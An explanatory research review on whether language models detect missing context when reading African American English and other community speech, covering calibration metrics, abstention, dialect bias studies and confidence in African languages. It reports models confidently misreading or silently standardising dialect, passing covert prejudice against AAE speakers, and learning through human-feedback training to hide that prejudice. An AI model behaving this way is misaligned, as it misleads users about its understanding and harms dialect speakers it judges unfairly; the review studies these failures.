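# Do Language Models Know When They Lack the Context to Read Dialect, Rap Lyrics, Irony and Coded Speech?

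## Missing context, confidence and abstention

People in the same community leave much unsaid because their listeners already know it. An outsider can understand every word and still get the meaning wrong. "Your kitchen is a mess" is a rude remark about a room when a dinner guest says it to a host, but it is more likely about hair when a hairdresser says it to a client. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, *kitchen* can also mean what Merriam-Webster defines as "the hair that grows at the nape of the neck". To tell which sense the speaker means, a reader has to know that the hair sense exists and who is talking to whom. A reader who doesn't know the hair sense will not notice that anything is missing, because the sentence also works as a remark about a room.

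People give sentences like this to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when they use them to translate messages, screen posts for abuse or summarise a conversation. The models learn from very large amounts of text that cover some communities much better than others. No model will interpret every line correctly, so users need to know whether a model's confidence falls when it lacks the knowledge a line depends on, and whether it then hedges, asks for context or declines to answer.

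A *reading* is the meaning that a model or a person assigns to a piece of speech. *Missing context* is knowledge that the right reading requires but that is neither in the text nor known to the reader. An *insider* belongs to the community whose speech is being read, and an *outsider* does not. Researchers score a model's reading against a *reference reading*, or against a spread of readings where people reasonably disagree.

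### Four kinds of missing context

One dictionary entry can supply the hair sense of *kitchen*, but grammar can mislead even a reader who knows every word. In AAE, an uninflected *be* marks something that happens regularly, so "your kitchen be messy" means that the kitchen is regularly messy, though it may be neat today. An outsider who takes *be* as a mistake for *is* will arrive at a fluent but wrong reading, that the kitchen is messy now.

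The meaning of other lines depends on the speaker and the audience. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, give the example "your English is very good", which is an insult when a white man says it to a non-white colleague but a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student. They collected about 1,000 such remarks from a crowdsourced archive of microaggressions and had GPT-3.5 write one harmless and one offensive setting for each. They tested models on the 344 cases on which all three human annotators agreed. Where the setting reversed the offensiveness of a remark, a model given only the words was 29% less accurate than one also given the setting. It is hard to attribute so large a drop only to the machine-written settings and American judgements.

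Even a reader who knows the speaker well may need to know the situation. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) cites Chun's 2007 account of Asian American high-school students who sometimes put on a "foreign speaker" style. A student might use it to accommodate immigrant parents or to mock someone in front of friends. A student who is quoting somebody else can do both in one utterance.

*The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies* (2024) makes finer distinctions, listing speaker, receiver, their relation, the context, norms, culture, ideology and communicative goals. The coarser split is useful because it separates missing knowledge by where it could come from. Developers can supply word meanings and grammar in advance, through training data or a glossary. But a model has to find out who wrote a particular line, to whom, and in what mood from the thread or the account that posted it, or by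 asking.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

A reader may be unable to tell what a line means because they lack knowledge that an insider has (*ignorance*) or because even an insider could not tell from the text alone (*ambiguity*). The technical literature uses *epistemic* uncertainty for gaps in a model's knowledge and *aleatoric* uncertainty for variation that more knowledge would not remove. Ambiguous wording is a major source of aleatoric uncertainty.

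*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for clarification or abstaining when the input is ambiguous, and hedging, using a tool or improving the model when knowledge is missing. An experiment in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) shows why the distinction matters. Six models answered real Google search questions, many of them ambiguous, and then the same questions rewritten to allow only one interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 59.1% to 68.7% correct, but removing the ambiguity barely helped Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that did not know the facts and went from 33.1% to 33.7%.

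The two conditions can also hide each other, which is the difficult case for community speech. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) separates *world ambiguity*, the set W of valid answers to a question, from *model ambiguity*, the subset M that a particular model can reach. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model with information about only the 2016 film can reach only the second. The paper concludes that a model should abstain if M is empty, answer if M holds one answer, and ask for clarification if M holds several.

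For the kitchen sentence, W is {room, hair}. A model without the hair sense has M = {room}, so under the rule it should answer. Tang and colleagues are right that such a model has no alternative to act on. But the hairdresser's client still gets a wrong reading with no sign of uncertainty, and a method that searches only the readings a model can already produce will not catch the error. In their tests, which included GPT-5.5, larger models reached more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

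Ignorance and ambiguity are also hard to tell apart from a model's output. One common method has the model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each one, then treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues show that the model's own ignorance distorts this measure. If the model knows one fact and reuses it for every version, the answers agree and the method misses the ambiguity. If the model is sensitive to wording, two paraphrases of one interpretation can draw different answers, and the method detects ambiguity where none exists. Their alternative counts distinct interpretations instead of comparing answers. Given one ambiguous and one unambiguous input, it scores the ambiguous one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the answer-based approach and 50% for chance.

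### Getting a confidence out of a model

*Confidence* is the probability a model gives that its reading is right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from uncertainty, which measures how widely belief spreads over all possible answers. Researchers usually obtain a model's confidence in one of three ways, each with its own weakness when the reader is an outsider.

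The confidence estimate that takes the least compute uses token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, a common score is the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. But *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes these next-token probabilities from the chance that the whole answer is correct. For example, "the room where you cook" and "the cooking area" express the same reading, but the model splits probability between them.

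The text before an answer also affects its token score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed the answers of five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and changed only the preceding text. The same answers, with the same accuracy, had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

The user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, when simply asked for a percentage, models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Phrases such as "possibly" or "I think" are more natural in conversation but harder to convert into a probability. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models' usage with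 a table of 115 such phrases built from human ratings, and found that models often use "possible" to express considerably higher confidence than people do.

A table translating each model's uncertainty phrases into confidence levels would work only if the model used those phrases consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets, estimating the confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions and checking the estimate on others. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12. A model's "probably" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence about a rap lyric than about the trivia questions used to build the table.

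A researcher can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and counting how often the answers agree in meaning. This requires neither token probabilities nor self-report. Liu and Cohan use a version of this method as their own measure of confidence, scoring each sentence by the share of the other samples that do not contradict it. The method takes several times as much computation, and it measures consistency. Tang and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce the same factual error every time. A model that has learned only the room sense of "kitchen" will very likely answer "room" all ten times it is asked about the messy kitchen, for an agreement score of 100%.

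### Calibration and ranking

Once every reading carries a confidence, there are two things to check. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the readings to which it gives 80%, 80% are right. In symbols, P(right | confidence = q) = q for every value of q. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the departure from this. The usual recipe sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

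ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

*AUROC* measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

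Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration, or vice versa. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 posts and gives 30% confidence to every right reading and 20% to every wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but its calibration is poor. It is 70 points underconfident on the right readings and 20 points overconfident on the wrong ones, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50. If the model instead gives 60% to every reading, ECE drops to zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because identical scores can't separate right readings from wrong ones.

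Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the confidence scores are used. A moderation team that can check only its 50 most doubtful posts a day needs good ranking, and it can work with scores that are all too high. A user who acts on a translation marked "90% sure" needs calibration.

Both measures depend on how the confidence scores were obtained. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, while the stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Which method looked better therefore depended on the prompt, even though the answers were the same. Duan and colleagues found that hedging phrases, converted with the human table, ranked GPT-4o's answers to science questions better than a token-based score did, but ranked its answers to school mathematics worse than chance. Reports of confidence results on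 one kind of speech should therefore state the elicitation method, and the results may not carry over to another kind.

### Abstention and coverage

*Abstention* means declining to give a single definite reading, whether by admitting ignorance, asking, or passing the case to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers. The simplest policy is to answer if confidence reaches a threshold, such as 80%, and abstain otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if higher-confidence readings are more often correct, raises accuracy on the cases the model still answers. How far to raise it depends on how bad a wrong reading is compared with no reading, and a scoring rule for abstention has to specify this.

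Accuracy after abstention means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answered. Baan and colleagues let models review ten of their own sampled answers before choosing to answer, ask or abstain, then computed accuracy only on the questions a model had not declined, as is standard. With one version of the prompt, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 60.2%, although the model had learned no new facts. Abstention accounted for most of the rise in the Qwen3 models. A model that declines questions it would have got wrong is more useful, but a model could also reach 100% accuracy by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

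By default, the models that Baan and colleagues tested rarely asked for clarification or abstained. Su and Cardie (2026) investigated why in *Knowing but Not Showing*, using ten older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. This was partly because they tended to call questions ambiguous, as they did noticeably worse on clear ones. When asked to answer the same ambiguous questions, they nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in only about 5% of cases.

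Adding retrieved passages lowered the rate further. If the same holds for slang, a model that looks up an unfamiliar word may become less likely to ask what the speaker meant by it. However, both experiments used factual questions and models much less capable than the best of late 2026.

### A thousand posts

Averages can hide a model's failures on community speech. Suppose a model reads 1,000 posts, 900 in mainstream English and 100 in a dialect, and reports 90% confidence in every reading.

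| Posts | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 900 | 828 | 92% | 90% | −2 points |
| Dialect | 100 | 72 | 72% | 90% | +18 points |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the pooled ECE is zero. But the model is overconfident by 18 points on the 100 dialect posts and underconfident by 2 points on the other 900, and these errors cancel when the posts are pooled.

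Applying the same correction to every post would not help either. Lowering every confidence to 72% would fix the dialect posts but leave the mainstream ones 20 points underconfident. A confidence threshold would also fail, because every post has the same 90% confidence and so they would all pass or all be blocked. Doing better requires either a confidence that varies with the dialect or an operator who knows which posts are in dialect and treats them separately.

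Detecting this overconfidence also requires enough dialect posts. With 100 posts, the 95% margin of error around 72% runs from roughly 63% to 81%, so the overconfidence is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 posts, the upper limit would rise to about 92%, and an evaluator could not rule out that the model was perfectly calibrated on dialect. A test set that samples posts in proportion to their frequency will often contain only about 20 dialect posts.

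A calibrated model can still be overconfident on some groups and underconfident on others. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the resulting error *grouping loss* and finds a lot of it in image and language classifiers, even after recalibration. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also finds it in language models' answers, where confidence errors vary with how well known the subject of the question is.

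*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) proposes calibrating confidence scores within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. This suits speech because a single post can be in dialect, ironic and addressed to a friend, but someone still has to define the groups.

Splitting results by group has already revealed calibration gaps between languages. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) trained XLM-R, an early multilingual model, on an English task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and computed ECE separately for each language. On a scale of 0 to 100, ECE was 7.32 for English and averaged 13.34 for the other languages, including 19.07 for Swahili. Rescaling the confidences with English data alone lowered the average for the other languages to 6.74. Rescaling with examples from each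 language, together with a training technique that discourages extreme confidence, lowered it to 4.05.

Outsiders have little published data to start from when judging how well calibrated current models are. The 2023 GPT-4 report included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no major model release since then that explicitly evaluated calibration, even as a single pooled figure.

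## African American English: what models misread and "correct"

Like habitual *be*, several other AAE rules can lead an outsider to a plausible but wrong reading. One is negative concord, where two or more negative words express a single negation. "She ain't never home" means that she is never home, but a reader who lets the negatives cancel will conclude that she sometimes is. AAE speakers can also leave out *is* or *are* (the copula), as in "she at work". An outsider may take the gap for a typing error or mistake the next word for a verb. "He faded" looks like the past tense of *fade*, but it can mean "he's high".

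That last example comes from *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* by Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023). They collected 346 AAE texts from social media, interviews, focus groups and hip-hop lyrics, and four AAE speakers rewrote them in SAE. GPT-4 and three other models attempted the same task. Human judges found that the models lost more of the meaning when turning AAE into SAE than when turning SAE into AAE, which suggests that they have trouble reading AAE as well as writing it.

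On inspection, the models seemed to handle *ain't*, double negation and habitual *be* correctly. They had more trouble with forms that also exist in SAE but mean something slightly different there. In AAE, *it* can mean *there*, so "It used to be broken controllers" means "there used to be broken controllers". GPT-4 rewrote it as "It used to be that controllers would break." ChatGPT turned "been wilding since a juvi", which the annotators read as being wild since youth, into reckless behaviour "since my time in juvenile detention". Neither answer contains any sign of doubt. A reader can recognise the dialect from an unfamiliar form such as *ain't*, but *it* and *been*, like *kitchen*, look like SAE.

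### Toxicity filters and judgements of speakers

Early work on AAE looked at classifiers that flag abusive posts. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that such classifiers could wrongly flag as many as 46% of harmless AAE posts. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) traces the problem partly to the people who labelled the training data. These annotators were more likely to call a comment abusive if it was in AAE, unless researchers had first drawn their attention to the author's dialect and race. The classifiers learned from the mistakes annotators made without that context.

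Xia and colleagues tried to fix this by training a classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from encoding dialect. On one dataset, this cut the share of harmless AAE tweets flagged as offensive from 20.9% to 17.7%. The original classifier had flagged a tweet beginning "I am hungry and I am dirty as hell bruh", whose author wanted a shower and some food. On a second dataset the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to measure.

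Labels like these would also distort a test of confidence. If the labels come from outsiders who mistake AAE for abuse, a classifier that repeats their mistakes with 90% confidence can appear perfectly calibrated.

A second line of work examines what models infer about the speaker. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched-guise technique, which psychologists developed to compare listeners' reactions to different ways of speaking. They gave models texts in AAE or SAE without mentioning race and asked about the writers. The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE. Training on human feedback widened the gap between the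 models' overt and covert stereotypes, because it mainly taught them to hide the prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias grows when a model judges the two varieties side by side.

These experiments don't show that the models misread anything, because a model could interpret a defendant's statement correctly and still judge the defendant more harshly for using the dialect.

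### The REAL-AAE study

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) introduces REAL-AAE, the largest collection so far of naturally written African American English (AAE) texts paired with Standard American English (SAE) versions. The original texts are tweets that an earlier project had linked to African American users. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE, then translated that version back into AAE, producing 17,479 triplets of an original, an SAE version and a back-translation.

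Three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 triplets. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed on whether the SAE version kept the meaning. This figure measures agreement between the annotators, not the share of translations that were faithful.

The study tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. In the first task, the models labeled each text as positive, negative or neutral. They gave the AAE and SAE versions of the same tweet different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

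Some of those differences could be the translator's fault. If Gemini made an angry tweet sound neutral, a model would be right to change its label. The researchers therefore introduced a measure called conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI):

cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translation label)

This measure counts only tweets for which the original and the back-translation get the same label. The back-translation was made from the SAE version, so if that version had lost the original sentiment, the back-translation would probably have lost it too. The measure also leaves out back-translations that the native speakers found unnatural. Among the remaining tweets, 13% to 48% of labels still differed, so translation errors explain only a small part of the disagreement.

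However, the filter doesn't remove a model's general instability. A model that picked one of three labels at random would score only 33% on cDGI, even with no dialect bias. One way to check for this instability is to measure how often a model gives the same label to the two AAE versions. The study doesn't report that rate directly, but readers can estimate it by dividing the share of triplets with three matching labels by the corresponding conditional agreement, if both figures cover the same tweets.

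| Model | Same label, AAE and SAE | cDGI | Same label, two AAE versions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 87% | 95% |
| Phi-4-14B | 81% | 83% | 94% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 80% | 82% | 91% |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | 78% | 79% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49% | 58% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 53% | 50% |

The first four models rarely change their label when a tweet is reworded within AAE, but do so much more often when it is put into SAE, which looks like a real effect of dialect. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama change their labels about as often between two AAE versions as between AAE and SAE, so the 53% at the top of the range is weak evidence of a dialect effect. The task also has no reference reading, so it doesn't show which label is wrong when two differ.

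### A preference for Standard English

The second part of the study splits each tweet in two and tests which continuation a model prefers. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers call this silent correction, because a model with this preference will tend to replace the user's dialect when it continues or edits their text.

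One measure was *perplexity*, which is one divided by the geometric mean of a text's token probabilities. It is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the text. All six models had lower perplexity on SAE continuations than on AAE ones, even when the first half of the tweet was in AAE.

Spelling is probably a cause as well as grammar. One tweet in the collection begins "My Fone Kno Me So Well", and its SAE version has both standard spelling and standard grammar. A model that handled AAE grammar without difficulty might still assign the SAE version a higher probability because of its spelling.

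When the models had to choose between the two continuations directly, their preferences differed. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation 59.9% of the time, Gemma-3 chose the AAE one 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%. The choice also depended on where the researchers cut the tweet. When they cut it at the midpoint, Phi-4's rate of choosing AAE rose from 40.1% to 60.1%. They attribute the increase to missing or repeated words at the join, which made the SAE continuation ungrammatical. Their main measure, based on the probabilities of the continuations, showed a preference for SAE in every model wherever they cut the tweet.

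The researchers then compared four classes of AAE features. Clause-level constructions, especially negative concord (double negation) such as "ain't nobody", were associated with the strongest preference for SAE in all six models. Markers of habitual or completed action, including habitual *be*, had a smaller effect. But the older models tested by Deas and colleagues already seemed to interpret double negation correctly, so a model can understand a construction and still prefer to replace it.

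### Changing the preference from inside

The researchers also tried to reduce the preference with *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs without changing its trained parameters. Each layer of a model processes text into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each layer, the researchers averaged the differences between the hidden states for 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts to get a "dialect direction".

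To find the layers that mattered most, they added noise to the model's representation of AAE words and then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where restoration did most to bring back a preference for AAE. While the model was running, they changed the hidden state h at each of those layers to

h′ = h + β × w × v

where v is the dialect direction, w is the layer's weight and β sets the overall strength.

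On 2,000 held-out pairs, steering made models choose an AAE continuation after an AAE opening more often, by 18 to 24 percentage points. Phi-4's rate rose from 39.3% to 58.3%. The rate of choosing SAE after an SAE opening changed by no more than about 3 points, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Agreement between sentiment labels also rose by 4 to 14 points. Prompting and fine-tuning had smaller effects on all the bias measures.

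Three native speakers then compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of comparisons and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They found the steered text exaggerated less often, at 5.1% against 35.2% for the unsteered text.

The multiple-choice measure seems to depend heavily on the items, so its figures call for some caution. Unsteered Gemma-3 chose AAE after an AAE opening 42.9% of the time on these pairs, compared with 63.4% in the main test, though the researchers warn that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

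The most useful finding for the question of missing context may be that the models have an internal dialect direction, which distinguishes AAE from SAE and which researchers can find and adjust. The researchers used it to change the models' style, but did not test whether a model could use it to detect that it might be misreading a sentence. Steering a model towards AAE also cannot supply a word meaning that the model never learned.

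### Questions asked in dialect

Questions with known answers test comprehension more directly. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used three multiple-choice tests: BoolQ (yes/no questions from Google searches), SciQ (school science) and MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects). A program called Multi-VALUE used grammatical rules to turn the questions into AAE and five other varieties of English, but left the answer options unchanged. The table shows three models' accuracy on the original and AAE questions.

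| Model | BoolQ, SAE → AAE | SciQ, SAE → AAE | MMLU, SAE → AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 71.3% → 67.8% | 94.3% → 93.3% | 34.1% → 34.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.4% → 82.7% | 96.6% → 96.1% | 61.3% → 59.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.7% → 85.9% | 97.7% → 97.0% | 71.5% → 69.7% |

The losses are small. Pan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, the share of questions that a model got right in SAE and wrong in dialect. This ranges from about 1% to 15% for AAE and reaches almost 22% for Singaporean English, the worst affected variety. But it counts only answers that changed from right to wrong. Gemma 2B lost 14.9% of its correct MMLU answers when the questions were in AAE, yet its overall score didn't fall, so it must have gained about as many. It scored 34% on questions with four options, so it was probably guessing much of the time.

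Replacing *there* with *it* lowered scores on the affected questions by an average of 3.1 points, the largest drop among the rules with a statistically significant effect. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "no" when asked whether there is a difference between a maid of honour and a chief bridesmaid, but answered "yes" when the wording changed to "is it a difference". GPT-4 misread the same feature in the sentence about broken controllers, so the problem appears in both human-written and artificial text.

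Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, found much larger losses. They had a language model convert questions into AAE and tested seven models. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science and from 80.4% to 68.7% on the humanities. The conversion may account for part of the drop. When the researchers turned the AAE questions back into SAE, 93.7% were equivalent in meaning to the originals, so the rest may have changed in conversion.

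Prompting GPT-4 to pay attention to dialect narrowed its overall gap on MMLU from 10.7 points to 6.9, and a combination of prompts narrowed it to 4.8. Where the prompts helped, the model already had the information it needed but did not use it by default.

In a smaller experiment, *That Ain't Right* (Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found almost no loss of accuracy for AAE. People marked the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 gave to 100 factual questions. Error rates for AAE were within 3 percentage points of those for SAE, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 100 questions, the experiment could easily have missed losses as small as those Pan and colleagues found. West African Pidgin English had a clearer effect, raising Grok's error rate from 56% to 69%.

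### Artificial dialect

Most of these question sets are AAE in a limited sense, because a program changed the grammar but kept the original vocabulary, topic and assumptions. One converted MMLU question begins "Y'all gotta construct a 94% confidence interval for a population proportion". Answering it requires no knowledge of slang, the speaker or the community, so a model can do well on thousands of questions like this without knowing what "he faded" means.

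Some direct evidence suggests that artificial dialect understates the problem. Pan and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2025), who had AAE speakers rewrite about 1,200 reasoning problems and found larger performance drops than with Multi-VALUE's versions. But artificial dialect can also overstate the problem, since a clumsy conversion may make a question hard for anyone to understand.

A reward model scores possible replies during training so that the language model learns to produce the kind people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models. On machine-translated AAE, they were on average 4 points less accurate at picking the reply people preferred than on the SAE originals. All 17 also scored SAE text higher than its AAE translation, and they scored SAE replies higher even when the user had written in AAE. Results were mixed on AAE written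 by people, with slightly more models favouring AAE than SAE. Those texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, so the two tests differ in more than who wrote the AAE.

Mire and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reward models also tend to give lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. So training with them may discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't understand a user, whatever the dialect.

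### AAE in pretraining data

A model first learns from a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for AAE in 12 such collections. An automatic classifier identified it in no more than 0.18% of the documents in any collection, and in as little as 0.007% in one widely used collection. Even these figures include many false positives. When AAE speakers checked a sample of the texts that the classifier had selected from C4, a common web collection, they found recognisable AAE features in fewer than half.

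Much of the remaining text poorly reflected how people speak. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were marketing by companies imitating AAE, and others contained rap lyrics. Developers also filter their data for quality and toxicity, and 13 of the 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English.

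A model may be less confident about an AAE construction that rarely appears in its training data. If the construction appears often in advertisements and jokes that imitate AAE, the model may be confident but have learned the wrong meaning. No one has tested this explanation on AAE, but it is a reason not to treat familiarity as evidence of understanding.

### Does confidence fall?

Several of these studies found that AAE is harder for models to predict than SAE. Pan and colleagues report that the average perplexity of SciQ questions rose from 47 in SAE to 241 in AAE, and to almost 1,200 in Singaporean English. They measured it with a separate model trained on FineWeb, a public web collection, so the figures don't show how predictable the questions were for the three models that answered them. The REAL-AAE study did measure perplexity in the models it tested. Those models assigned lower probabilities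 to AAE tokens, which could have served as a signal that the text was unfamiliar.

Higher perplexity doesn't imply that the models were less confident in their readings, because perplexity measures how expected the user's words are, while confidence concerns what the model takes them to mean. "My Fone Kno Me So Well" is improbable text, but its meaning is obvious. GPT-4 misread "It used to be broken controllers" even though the words and their order are ordinary. On SciQ, perplexity rose about fivefold in AAE while GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by less than one point. If the model's confidence had dropped in proportion to perplexity, it would have become badly underconfident.

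Even if a model's internal signal tracked misreading, its answers might not reflect that signal. The table shows how close each study came to measuring confidence or abstention.

| Study | Accuracy on AAE | Signal of uncertainty | Confidence in the reading | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deas and colleagues (2023) | Human ratings of meaning | Probabilities of hidden words | Not measured | Not measured |
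| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Perplexity from a separate model | Not measured | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Variation in repeated answers, tentative wording | Not measured | Not measured |
| Coggins and colleagues | Yes | None | Not measured | Observed, not counted |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | No, only consistency of labels | Perplexity of continuations | Not measured | Not measured |

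The work on toxicity classifiers, covert prejudice and reward models described above didn't measure confidence in a reading either.

Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing whether models are less certain when they read AAE. They asked each model 100 questions, ten times each, and measured the entropy of its answers, which is zero if the answer never changes and higher the more the answers vary. GPT-4's average entropy was 0.54 for SAE and 0.90 for AAE. If the unit is bits, those values roughly correspond to splitting ten responses nine to one and seven to three between two answers. For all seven models, entropy was 0.27 to 0.47 higher for AAE and accuracy was 9 to 14 points lower. The models' explanations also contained more tentative words when the question was in AAE.

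Measured by repeated sampling, a standard method, these models were less certain of their answers in AAE. This suggests that a system could detect some of the difficulty. But the researchers did not report whether the answers varied most on the questions that a model got wrong, which AUROC would measure, or whether confidence fell by as much as accuracy. The questions also came from exams, so the variation could reflect uncertainty about the facts rather than difficulty understanding the question.

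There is even less evidence on abstention. Coggins and colleagues noticed that when a model answered wrongly, it rarely indicated that it had not understood the question, but they did not count how often this happened. In one case, a model mistook "Chai", a West African interjection, for the name of a scientist in a question about NASA. Their instructions also limited answers to fewer than 20 words, which left little room to ask what a word meant.

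Researchers have directly measured models' confidence on some other kinds of language that are rare in models' training data, including Indian English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured it for 16 African languages.

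## African languages, Indian English and local facts: where confidence has been measured

The studies that measure confidence directly cover exam questions in African languages, local facts in 11 languages, and one dialect, Indian English. None of this is subcultural speech, and the questions have fixed answers that don't depend on who is speaking or to whom. A model can also recognise Yoruba from the first few words of a question, but nothing in "your kitchen is a mess" marks it as AAE.

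These studies are still useful because they test models on languages and places that are thinly covered in their training data. If confidence doesn't fall when the unfamiliarity is obvious, there is less reason to expect it to fall when a familiar word has an unfamiliar sense. Researchers comparing a model's confidence on two varieties of English also have to account for unequal difficulty, just as those comparing languages do.

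### Sixteen African languages

The most detailed of these studies is *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, from November 2026. Its main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions in five subjects, professionally translated into 16 languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. The study analysed ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It excluded three other models adapted for African languages because they did no better than guessing, even in English.

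The study measured confidence by token probability, the percentage the model stated, and agreement among ten sampled answers. The table gives the token-probability results for the seven models used for most of the analysis. Each cell shows the English result, then the average for the African languages.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55% → 31% | 0.41 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.54 |
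| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 33% | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.79 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% → 34% | 0.27 → 0.50 | 0.82 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% → 33% | 0.24 → 0.47 | 0.77 → 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% → 38% | 0.25 → 0.41 | 0.84 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% → 39% | 0.15 → 0.48 | 0.90 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% → 40% | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.88 → 0.63 |

Overall, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, so confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

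The models differed in how far their confidence fell. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, a model's average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Llama's confidence fell from about 83% to 57%, nearly as much as its accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B's confidence fell only from about 97% to 87%, while its accuracy fell by 43 points. But even Llama's confidence was not much better than chance at separating its wrong answers from its right ones.

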